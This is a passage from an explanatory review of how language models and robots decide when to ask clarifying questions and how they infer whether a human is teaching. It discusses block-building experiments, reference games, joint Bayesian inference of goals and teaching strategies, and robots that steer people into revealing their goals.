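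At the end, Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers. All three found Pia easier to follow, but they said this was because Lisa left out more, although each speaker left something out 12 times. Claude came closest to the real difference, commenting that "Lisa sometimes assumed I would infer colors or stack heights from context", even though its ratings had hardly reflected that difference.

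The mistaken explanation could affect what a model does next. If Lisa's only fault were that she left out more, it would make sense to ask whenever anything was missing, whoever was speaking. The model would vary its questions by speaker only if it inferred that the same kind of gap was safe with one speaker and risky with the other.

These three models were also among the more promising candidates. Bila and colleagues dropped Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 after a pilot because their confidence stayed at the top of the scale even when instructions were incomplete. They excluded DeepSeek-R1 because it made too many mistakes on complete instructions and didn't follow the answer format.

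### Whom the models asked

In the second experiment, the models could ask questions instead of rating their confidence, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, answered those questions. The last column of the table is the average score over all 40 instructions, calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
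| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

A builder whose only mistakes were wrong inferences would score 240 by never asking, 280 by always asking and 340 by asking only Lisa. All three models scored below 240. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower, because it lost about 119 points by asking questions. It lost half of those points by asking Pia for details it could have inferred.

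GPT-5.1 made the pragmatic robot's mistake with Lisa, whose context misled it two-thirds of the time. Gemini made the literal robot's mistake with Pia. Under this scoring, the first mistake loses up to 100 points and the second up to 60.

Wrong inferences don't explain all the errors. Bila and colleagues write that avoiding questions "caps accuracy at 73.1%", but a builder that never asked and otherwise made no mistakes would get 80% right. Gemini asked about almost every missing detail and still got nearly 6 of 40 structures wrong. If it built from complete instructions as reliably as in the first experiment, about five of those errors came after it received the missing detail.

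The sample is also small. Bila and colleagues count 168 questions across all three models, which implies only four sessions per model. If so, Claude's one extra question to Lisa per session adds up to four, too few to show that it was adjusting to her.

Bila and colleagues conclude that the models detect Lisa's unreliability but fail to act on it. That may be right, but the ratings and the questions come from separate sessions. Asking for a rating after every structure may have made the models track more closely how often each speaker misled them. A stricter test would collect both in the same session, with a rating each time before the model decides whether to ask a question.

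Asking can also hide the evidence that a speaker is unreliable. A builder that always asks Lisa never makes a wrong inference, so it gets no negative feedback from trusting her. To learn that she is unreliable, it has to compare her answers with what it would have guessed. This may be partly why Gemini kept questioning both speakers.

It can't explain GPT-5.1, which repeatedly lost points with Lisa and still didn't ask. Its instructions included the line "Only one question is allowed", which meant one per structure, but the model could have held back because it read this as one for the whole session. It may also have been too sure of its guesses. A rating of 2.75 out of 4 doesn't show whether it put its chance of being right above or below 75%.

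All three companies have since released newer models. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a comparison of coding benchmarks, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash. Bila and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their results may not hold for the newer ones.

### Whom people asked

An earlier experiment gave reason to expect that people would adjust their questions. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues asked 96 people which of three pictures a speaker meant. One speaker chose her messages to be clear. The other chose at random from all the messages that were true of her picture, so the pragmatic reading was right only two times in three. People mostly kept to the pragmatic reading with both speakers, but they grew more confident with the first and less confident with the second. Naszádi and colleagues predicted that lower confidence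 would lead people to ask for clarification in a natural conversation.

Mayn tested this with 80 people who followed instructions from Pia and Lisa in the block game. Participants could type a question whenever an instruction seemed unclear, but they knew nobody would answer. They believed the speakers had taken part in an earlier study.

Forty of the 80 people asked at least one question anyway. Together, they asked 297 questions about Lisa's underspecified instructions and 220 about Pia's, or about 7.4 and 5.5 per person. They therefore asked about 62% of Lisa's underspecified instructions and 46% of Pia's. (Bila and colleagues give 37.1% and 27.5% because they divide by all 20 instructions.) In Mayn's analysis, which covers all 80 people, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

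People asked the unreliable speaker more often, though they were far from the ideal policy of never asking Pia. The difference was about two questions per person, only one more than Claude's. The human result is more convincing mainly because it comes from many more sessions.

The comparison is also rough because the two set-ups differ. People saw the blocks on a screen and got a picture of the intended structure afterwards, while the models worked with lists of coordinates. The models lost 5 points for each question and got a useful answer. People only had to type their question, but they got no answer, so their questions show when they felt they needed an answer, not whether they would have given up points for it. A fair comparison would score people the same way and answer their questions.

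Most people did not change what they built in response to Lisa. Only 6% of structures from underspecified instructions were deliberate guesses at a different colour or number, although people guessed more often with Lisa than with Pia. On these instructions, their confidence fell with Lisa and rose with Pia, while on complete instructions it was unaffected. Like Gemini, people carried some of their experience over from one speaker to the next. Those who worked with Lisa first were less confident with Pia than those who worked with Pia first.

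### Whether the answer helps

The 75% threshold assumes that a builder who asks always gets the structure right. Gemini's errors and a study of clarification in a simpler task both suggest that this assumption is unsafe. If the builder can still go wrong after hearing the answer, then under this scoring a question is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a correct structure by more than 25 percentage points.

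Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, showed models three grids of nine coloured squares and a person's description of one of them. They first asked the models which grid the speaker meant. In a second run, they told the models to ask a question if they were uncertain.

GPT-5-mini asked questions about 13% of the descriptions. It asked more often when the grids looked alike (17%) than when they were easy to tell apart (6%). In the first run, it had correctly interpreted 71% of the descriptions it later questioned, compared with 91% overall, so it mostly asked where it was more likely to be wrong. But even perfect answers would barely have made up for the block game's penalty for asking, since they could have raised its accuracy on those descriptions by at most 29 percentage points.

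The larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 72 billion parameters, asked questions about 24% of the descriptions, and the difficulty of a description made little difference to whether it asked. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. Others just asked which grid the speaker meant. One of the researchers answered all 116 questions, giving a clearer description when a question was no use. The model's accuracy on those items went from 78% to 74%. This drop of four items could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement that would justify asking. The smaller Qwen model almost never asked, although it was right only about half the time.

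Each description in this test stood alone, so the models could not learn that one speaker was clearer than another. The test does show that models can fail at two earlier steps, recognising when they are likely to be wrong and asking a question whose answer they can use.

Both experiments also told the models that they could ask questions. Without being told this, models may ask much less often. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could recognise when a question was ambiguous but hardly ever asked for clarification. Models in the Claude family asked most often. All the models asked even less when given background passages, which is a risk with a speaker like Lisa, because the context seems to settle what she means when it doesn't.

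The actual burden of a question is harder to establish. Bila and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed penalty of 5 points doesn't reflect how this burden varies in real conversations, and some people may even welcome a question. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered an assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check its work, though they didn't rate its responses as significantly more useful. If questions were no burden overall, the builder could ask both speakers about every gap and would gain nothing by telling them apart. But people who welcome an occasional question may not welcome an assistant that asks about more than half of their instructions, as Gemini did.

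## Robots that infer whether the human is teaching, or prompt her to reveal her goal

A robot that can't tell whether its user is teaching can infer how she teaches from her behaviour, just as it infers her goal. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot that infers both at once. A robot can also act so that the user's next action reveals her goal, even if she isn't trying to reveal it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, tested this in a kitchen with 30 possible recipes. Both methods did well in simulation, but neither was tested on anyone outside the research team.

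### One belief about the goal and the teacher

In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person and a robot sort screws into short and long. The person points to one short screw, and the robot has to work out her cutoff between the two groups. She may pick any short screw at random, much as an oblivious human would. Or she may pick the longest screw she counts as short, which is a pedagogic action because it shows the robot the cutoff.

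Write θ for the goal (here, the position of the line) and φ for her teaching strategy. The robot holds a belief about every combination of the two, and it updates this belief after each action $u$ in situation $x$:

$$b'(\theta, \phi) \propto b(\theta, \phi)\, P(u \mid x, \theta, \phi)$$

The robot calculates a goal's probability by adding up its belief in that goal across all the strategies. A robot that starts out certain of one strategy is either literal or pragmatic, depending on the strategy.

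In a simplified version with invented numbers, there are ten screws, and the number of short ones is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. The human never makes a mistake, and she points to the fourth-shortest screw. A robot that assumes she is teaching is certain that exactly four screws are short. A robot that assumes she picks a short screw at random gives this a probability of 23%, because any number from four to ten would fit. The joint robot, which initially considers both strategies equally likely, gives it 60%.

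If she points to the fourth screw again, the probability that she is teaching rises to 84%, and the probability of exactly four short screws rises to 89%. If she points to the second screw instead, she can't be choosing the longest short screw each time, so the robot concludes that she picks at random, and the probability of exactly four short screws falls to 33%. The robot learns how to interpret her choices from their consistency, without being told the right answer.

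Losey and O'Malley ran a noisier version with 100,000 simulated users. Over repeated rounds, the joint robot sorted more screws correctly than robots that always assumed one strategy. It also beat a robot that considered both strategies but never updated how likely each was. The joint robot and the non-updating robot did equally well after the first screw, because neither had yet had a chance to learn about the user.

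The joint robot also recovered from an inaccurate initial estimate. In one run, 90% of users pointed to screws near the line, but the robots started with the estimate that the two strategies were equally common. The robot that never updated this estimate did worse than one that treated every user as pointing near the line. The joint robot's performance approached that of a robot that was given each user's strategy.

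### Learning who teaches on the grass

The same method applies to the walk past the grass. Suppose that a share $p$ of people are pedagogic and the rest are oblivious, and that the robot knows $p$ but not which kind of person it is watching. (The figures for this example are simple arithmetic on the invented penalties used earlier, not results from Losey and O'Malley.) When the grass is allowed, only oblivious people ever take the pavement, and they do so half the time. After a walk on the pavement, the belief that the grass is allowed is therefore

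$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1-p}{2}}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1-p}{2} + \tfrac12} = \frac{1-p}{3-p}$$

This belief is 1/3 if nobody teaches, the same as the literal robot's, and 0 if everybody does, the same as the pragmatic robot's. A wrong guess loses 10 points and a question loses 2, so the robot should ask when the belief is above 1/5, which is when $p$ is below 1/2.

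With a stranger who takes a single walk, this robot switches from asking to guessing at the break-even share found earlier, so its average loss equals that of whichever fixed robot is better for that $p$.

The robot gains from watching the same person on several lawns, each with its own rule. If half of all people teach, the literal robot and the pragmatic robot both lose an average of 1.25 points per walk. A robot that knew who was teaching would ask only the oblivious people and lose an average of 0.75 points.

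At $p = 1/2$, a walk on the grass raises the probability that she is pedagogic to 2/3, because teachers take the grass on half of their walks and oblivious people on a quarter. A walk on the pavement lowers it to 2/5. If she takes the pavement and the robot later learns that the grass was allowed, she must be oblivious, because a teacher would have taken the grass. An oblivious person reveals herself this way on one lawn in four, if the robot finds out the rule.

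A robot that wrongly infers teaching may not discover its mistake. Suppose an oblivious human happens to cross the first lawn. The robot thinks she is probably teaching, so it guesses "forbidden" without asking after each of her next two walks on the pavement. Each guess has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and because the robot doesn't ask, it gets no answer that could expose the mistake. Its estimate of the probability that she is teaching falls back below 1/2 only as the pavement walks accumulate, and it asks again after the third.

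### How well joint inference did against fixed strategies

Losey and O'Malley's main test used an 8-by-8 grid. A simulated user labelled each square with the direction she would move from there, and the robot inferred which features of the squares she valued. A number φ between −1 and 1 set her strategy. At 0 she behaved like the Boltzmann-rational expert of ordinary IRL. A positive φ biased her towards neighbouring squares with higher rewards, and a negative φ biased her towards those with lower rewards.

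The researchers varied the number of features and how reliably users chose good moves, and simulated 100 users for each of nine combinations. They compared the joint robot with two others, one that assumed φ = −1 for every user and one that assumed φ = 1. When the robots acted on what they had learned, the joint robot lost significantly less reward than either of the others in all nine combinations. It also estimated the user's values more accurately in every case but one, where it tied with the robot that assumed φ = 1.

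These baselines were weak, however. The users' strategies were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so a robot that assumed either extreme was wrong by 1 on average. A literal robot, which assumes φ = 0, would have been wrong by only 0.5, but it was not included. The test therefore shows that inferring the strategy beats assuming an extreme one, but not how much it would improve on a literal robot. The strategies also differ from teaching as Milli and Dragan model it, because none of these users considers what the robot believes.

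In a follow-up, users moved completely at random some of the time, which the robot's model did not allow for. The joint robot estimated φ less accurately as the noise increased, but it still lost less reward than its rivals and about as little as a robot that knew the true φ. Losey and O'Malley take this as evidence that the method copes with users who fit none of its strategies. This is a mild test, because random moves don't consistently point to a wrong goal, and each user's other moves still followed a strategy the robot's model included.

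Real people may depart from the models more systematically. Milli and Dragan found that using a mixed model of people did not fix the problems with their pragmatic robot, so adding more strategies does not guarantee better inferences. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) suggests that machines could start from models of how people judge whether a partner means to inform them. Experiments would still have to show that a robot with such a model can distinguish someone who is teaching from someone who is acting without trying to teach.

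### Making the next action informative

The robot doesn't need to know whether the human is teaching if teachers and oblivious people would act the same way. In the path example, it could park a cart on the pavement to make that route slower. An oblivious human who is allowed on the grass then has a reason to cross it every time, as a teacher would. If she still takes the pavement, the robot can infer that the grass is forbidden, whether or not she is teaching.

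She bears the loss, though. If going round the cart loses her $d$ points and the grass is forbidden half the time, the average loss is $d/2$. With equal numbers of teachers and oblivious people, this beats both fixed robots only if $d$ is below 2.5. A longer detour might also tempt her onto forbidden grass, and the robot would then learn the wrong rule. (These figures are arithmetic on the same invented penalties.)

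*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) is an earlier example of a robot probing people in this way. It planned actions for an autonomous car that would reveal whether another driver was paying attention, such as edging into her lane or braking slightly in front of her. An attentive driver reacts, while a distracted one may not. In simulation and in a user study, this probing identified the driver's state significantly more accurately than watching passively.

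Ghose and colleagues look for what they call critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. They measure this by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action she might take in situation $s$ if she had goal $i$, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If $D$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, the cart raises the disagreement between "allowed" and "forbidden" from 0.5 to 1 for an oblivious human.

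To reach such a point, the robot simulates its own possible moves and her likely replies several turns ahead. It scores each sequence by how useful its moves would be for the task and how much her next action would reveal. It makes the first move in the highest-scoring sequence, observes what she does, updates its belief and plans again.

In the kitchen, the robot's useful actions are those that suit many recipes. Suppose the human wants either salad or stew. If the robot puts the kale in the pan, it has guessed stew. If it fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, its work helps either way, and she still has to put the kale in the bowl or the pan herself, which shows which dish she wants.

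Unlike Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method, this planner assigns value to making the human's next turn more informative. It could therefore have helped the literal robot in the block-building task choose a first block that would let her correct it.

### Thirty recipes and a game of hide-and-seek

Ghose and colleagues simulated a human and a robot who took turns to cook one of 30 dishes, including several kinds of oatmeal, smoothie and stew. Without unnecessary moves, a dish took 18.7 steps on average. The researchers also cooked two dishes with a real robot arm, and one researcher played the human. The table gives the number of extra steps.

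| Robot | Average over simulated dishes | Kale and tomato smoothie, real robot | Nut and chocolate parfait, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical points, using past actions | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximises information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The second robot adapts the method of Sadigh and colleagues. The third uses an earlier method from *Planning with Critical Decision Points*, by Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues. Bayesian Delegation infers the human's most likely goal from what she has done and helps with it, without trying to make her actions more revealing.

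The first robot usually stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through the dish, earlier than the others. Looking for critical points was not enough by itself. The robot in the third row ignored what had already happened and fetched combinations of items that no recipe uses. The full method also did better than versions that favoured only widely useful actions or only informative ones.

The rules may exaggerate its advantage. The robot had to act on every turn, so when it was unsure it had to risk an unnecessary step. If waiting were allowed, a robot that waited for its first five turns and then knew the dish would lose five steps, fewer than any of the three rivals lost. The simulated human was also unusually predictable, because she made no mistakes and followed the same kinds of action sequence that the robot's goal predictor was trained on.

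The second test shows that the method can get information from someone who doesn't want to give it. A robot played hide-and-seek against a hider with a secret route. The robot let the hider see it, which made her flee towards a spot where the possible routes diverged. It then moved out of sight and watched which way she went. In simulation, it caught the hider faster than two simpler seekers in all four settings. With real robots and a researcher steering the hider, it took 27 time steps on average, while the simpler seekers took 24 and 39 steps longer.

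Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022) provide better evidence that this kind of steering helps real users in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*. They studied assistive robots that people control through very limited devices, such as a straw they sip or puff on. If two cups lie in the same direction, a command to move forward fits both, but from a position between them, left and right would mean different cups. When the robot was unsure of the goal, it moved to a nearby position where the next command would be as informative as possible. In a study with nine people, this reduced the time they needed, the number of turns they took and how often they had to switch control modes.

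### What steering does to her choices

Gopinath and colleagues compare their method to nudging in behavioural economics, where someone changes the setting of a choice without removing any options or making them more costly. The cooking robot goes further because it uses up the general steps people could take, which Ghose and colleagues describe as "effectively pushing them to take specific actions". A cook who wants to put off choosing between salad and stew therefore has fewer ways to do so. The robot may hurry her into a choice and then treat it as what she wanted all along.

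In the kitchen, this pressure is slight and she gets her meal sooner. Braking in front of a driver to test her attention is more dangerous, and Sadigh and colleagues keep collision avoidance in the car's objective while it probes. They add that researchers still need to find out which kinds of probing people will accept. An oblivious human is especially unlikely to object, because she doesn't know the robot has anything to find out.

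### When she changes, slips or fits no type

Joint inference needs time to learn how a person teaches. In the block-building task, the person places only one informative block, so the robot would have to rely only on its starting estimate of how many people signal. Steering can work with a single human action, but only if the robot first has a move that makes that action informative without spoiling the task.

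Losey and O'Malley assume that her strategy stays the same whatever the robot does. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), which analyses 20 studies of people teaching robots, gives reason to doubt this. In some of those studies, people exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing for a robot that wasn't learning, but whose scripted gaze and responses made it look as if it was. A robot's behaviour can therefore lead an oblivious human to start teaching, perhaps as soon as the robot hesitates or asks its first question.

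In the grass example, the simple update could not handle such a change. Once the robot has seen her take the pavement past a lawn where walking was allowed, it gives teaching a probability of 0, and no later walk can raise it. Losey and O'Malley suggest letting the robot gradually forget old evidence or expect occasional changes. If the robot assumes a 10% chance before each walk that she has picked her strategy again at even odds, the probability that she is teaching rises to 5% and can grow from there. But the robot then also takes longer to become sure of the strategy of people who never change theirs.

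Ghose and colleagues similarly assume that her goal stays fixed throughout the task, and also that she makes no mistakes. Steering makes a mistake more damaging, because the robot has chosen the moment when a single action will most change its beliefs about her goal. If she absent-mindedly puts the kale in the pan, a robot that doesn't allow for mistakes will rule out salad.

Behaviour outside every modelled type is harder to deal with because the robot may not notice it. Both people in the grass example obey the rule. Suppose the robot instead meets someone who always takes the shortcut across the grass, whether or not it is allowed. Each time she crosses, the robot concludes that the grass is allowed and doubles its odds that she is teaching. After three crossings, it puts the probability that she is teaching at 8/9 and has no reason to ask her anything.
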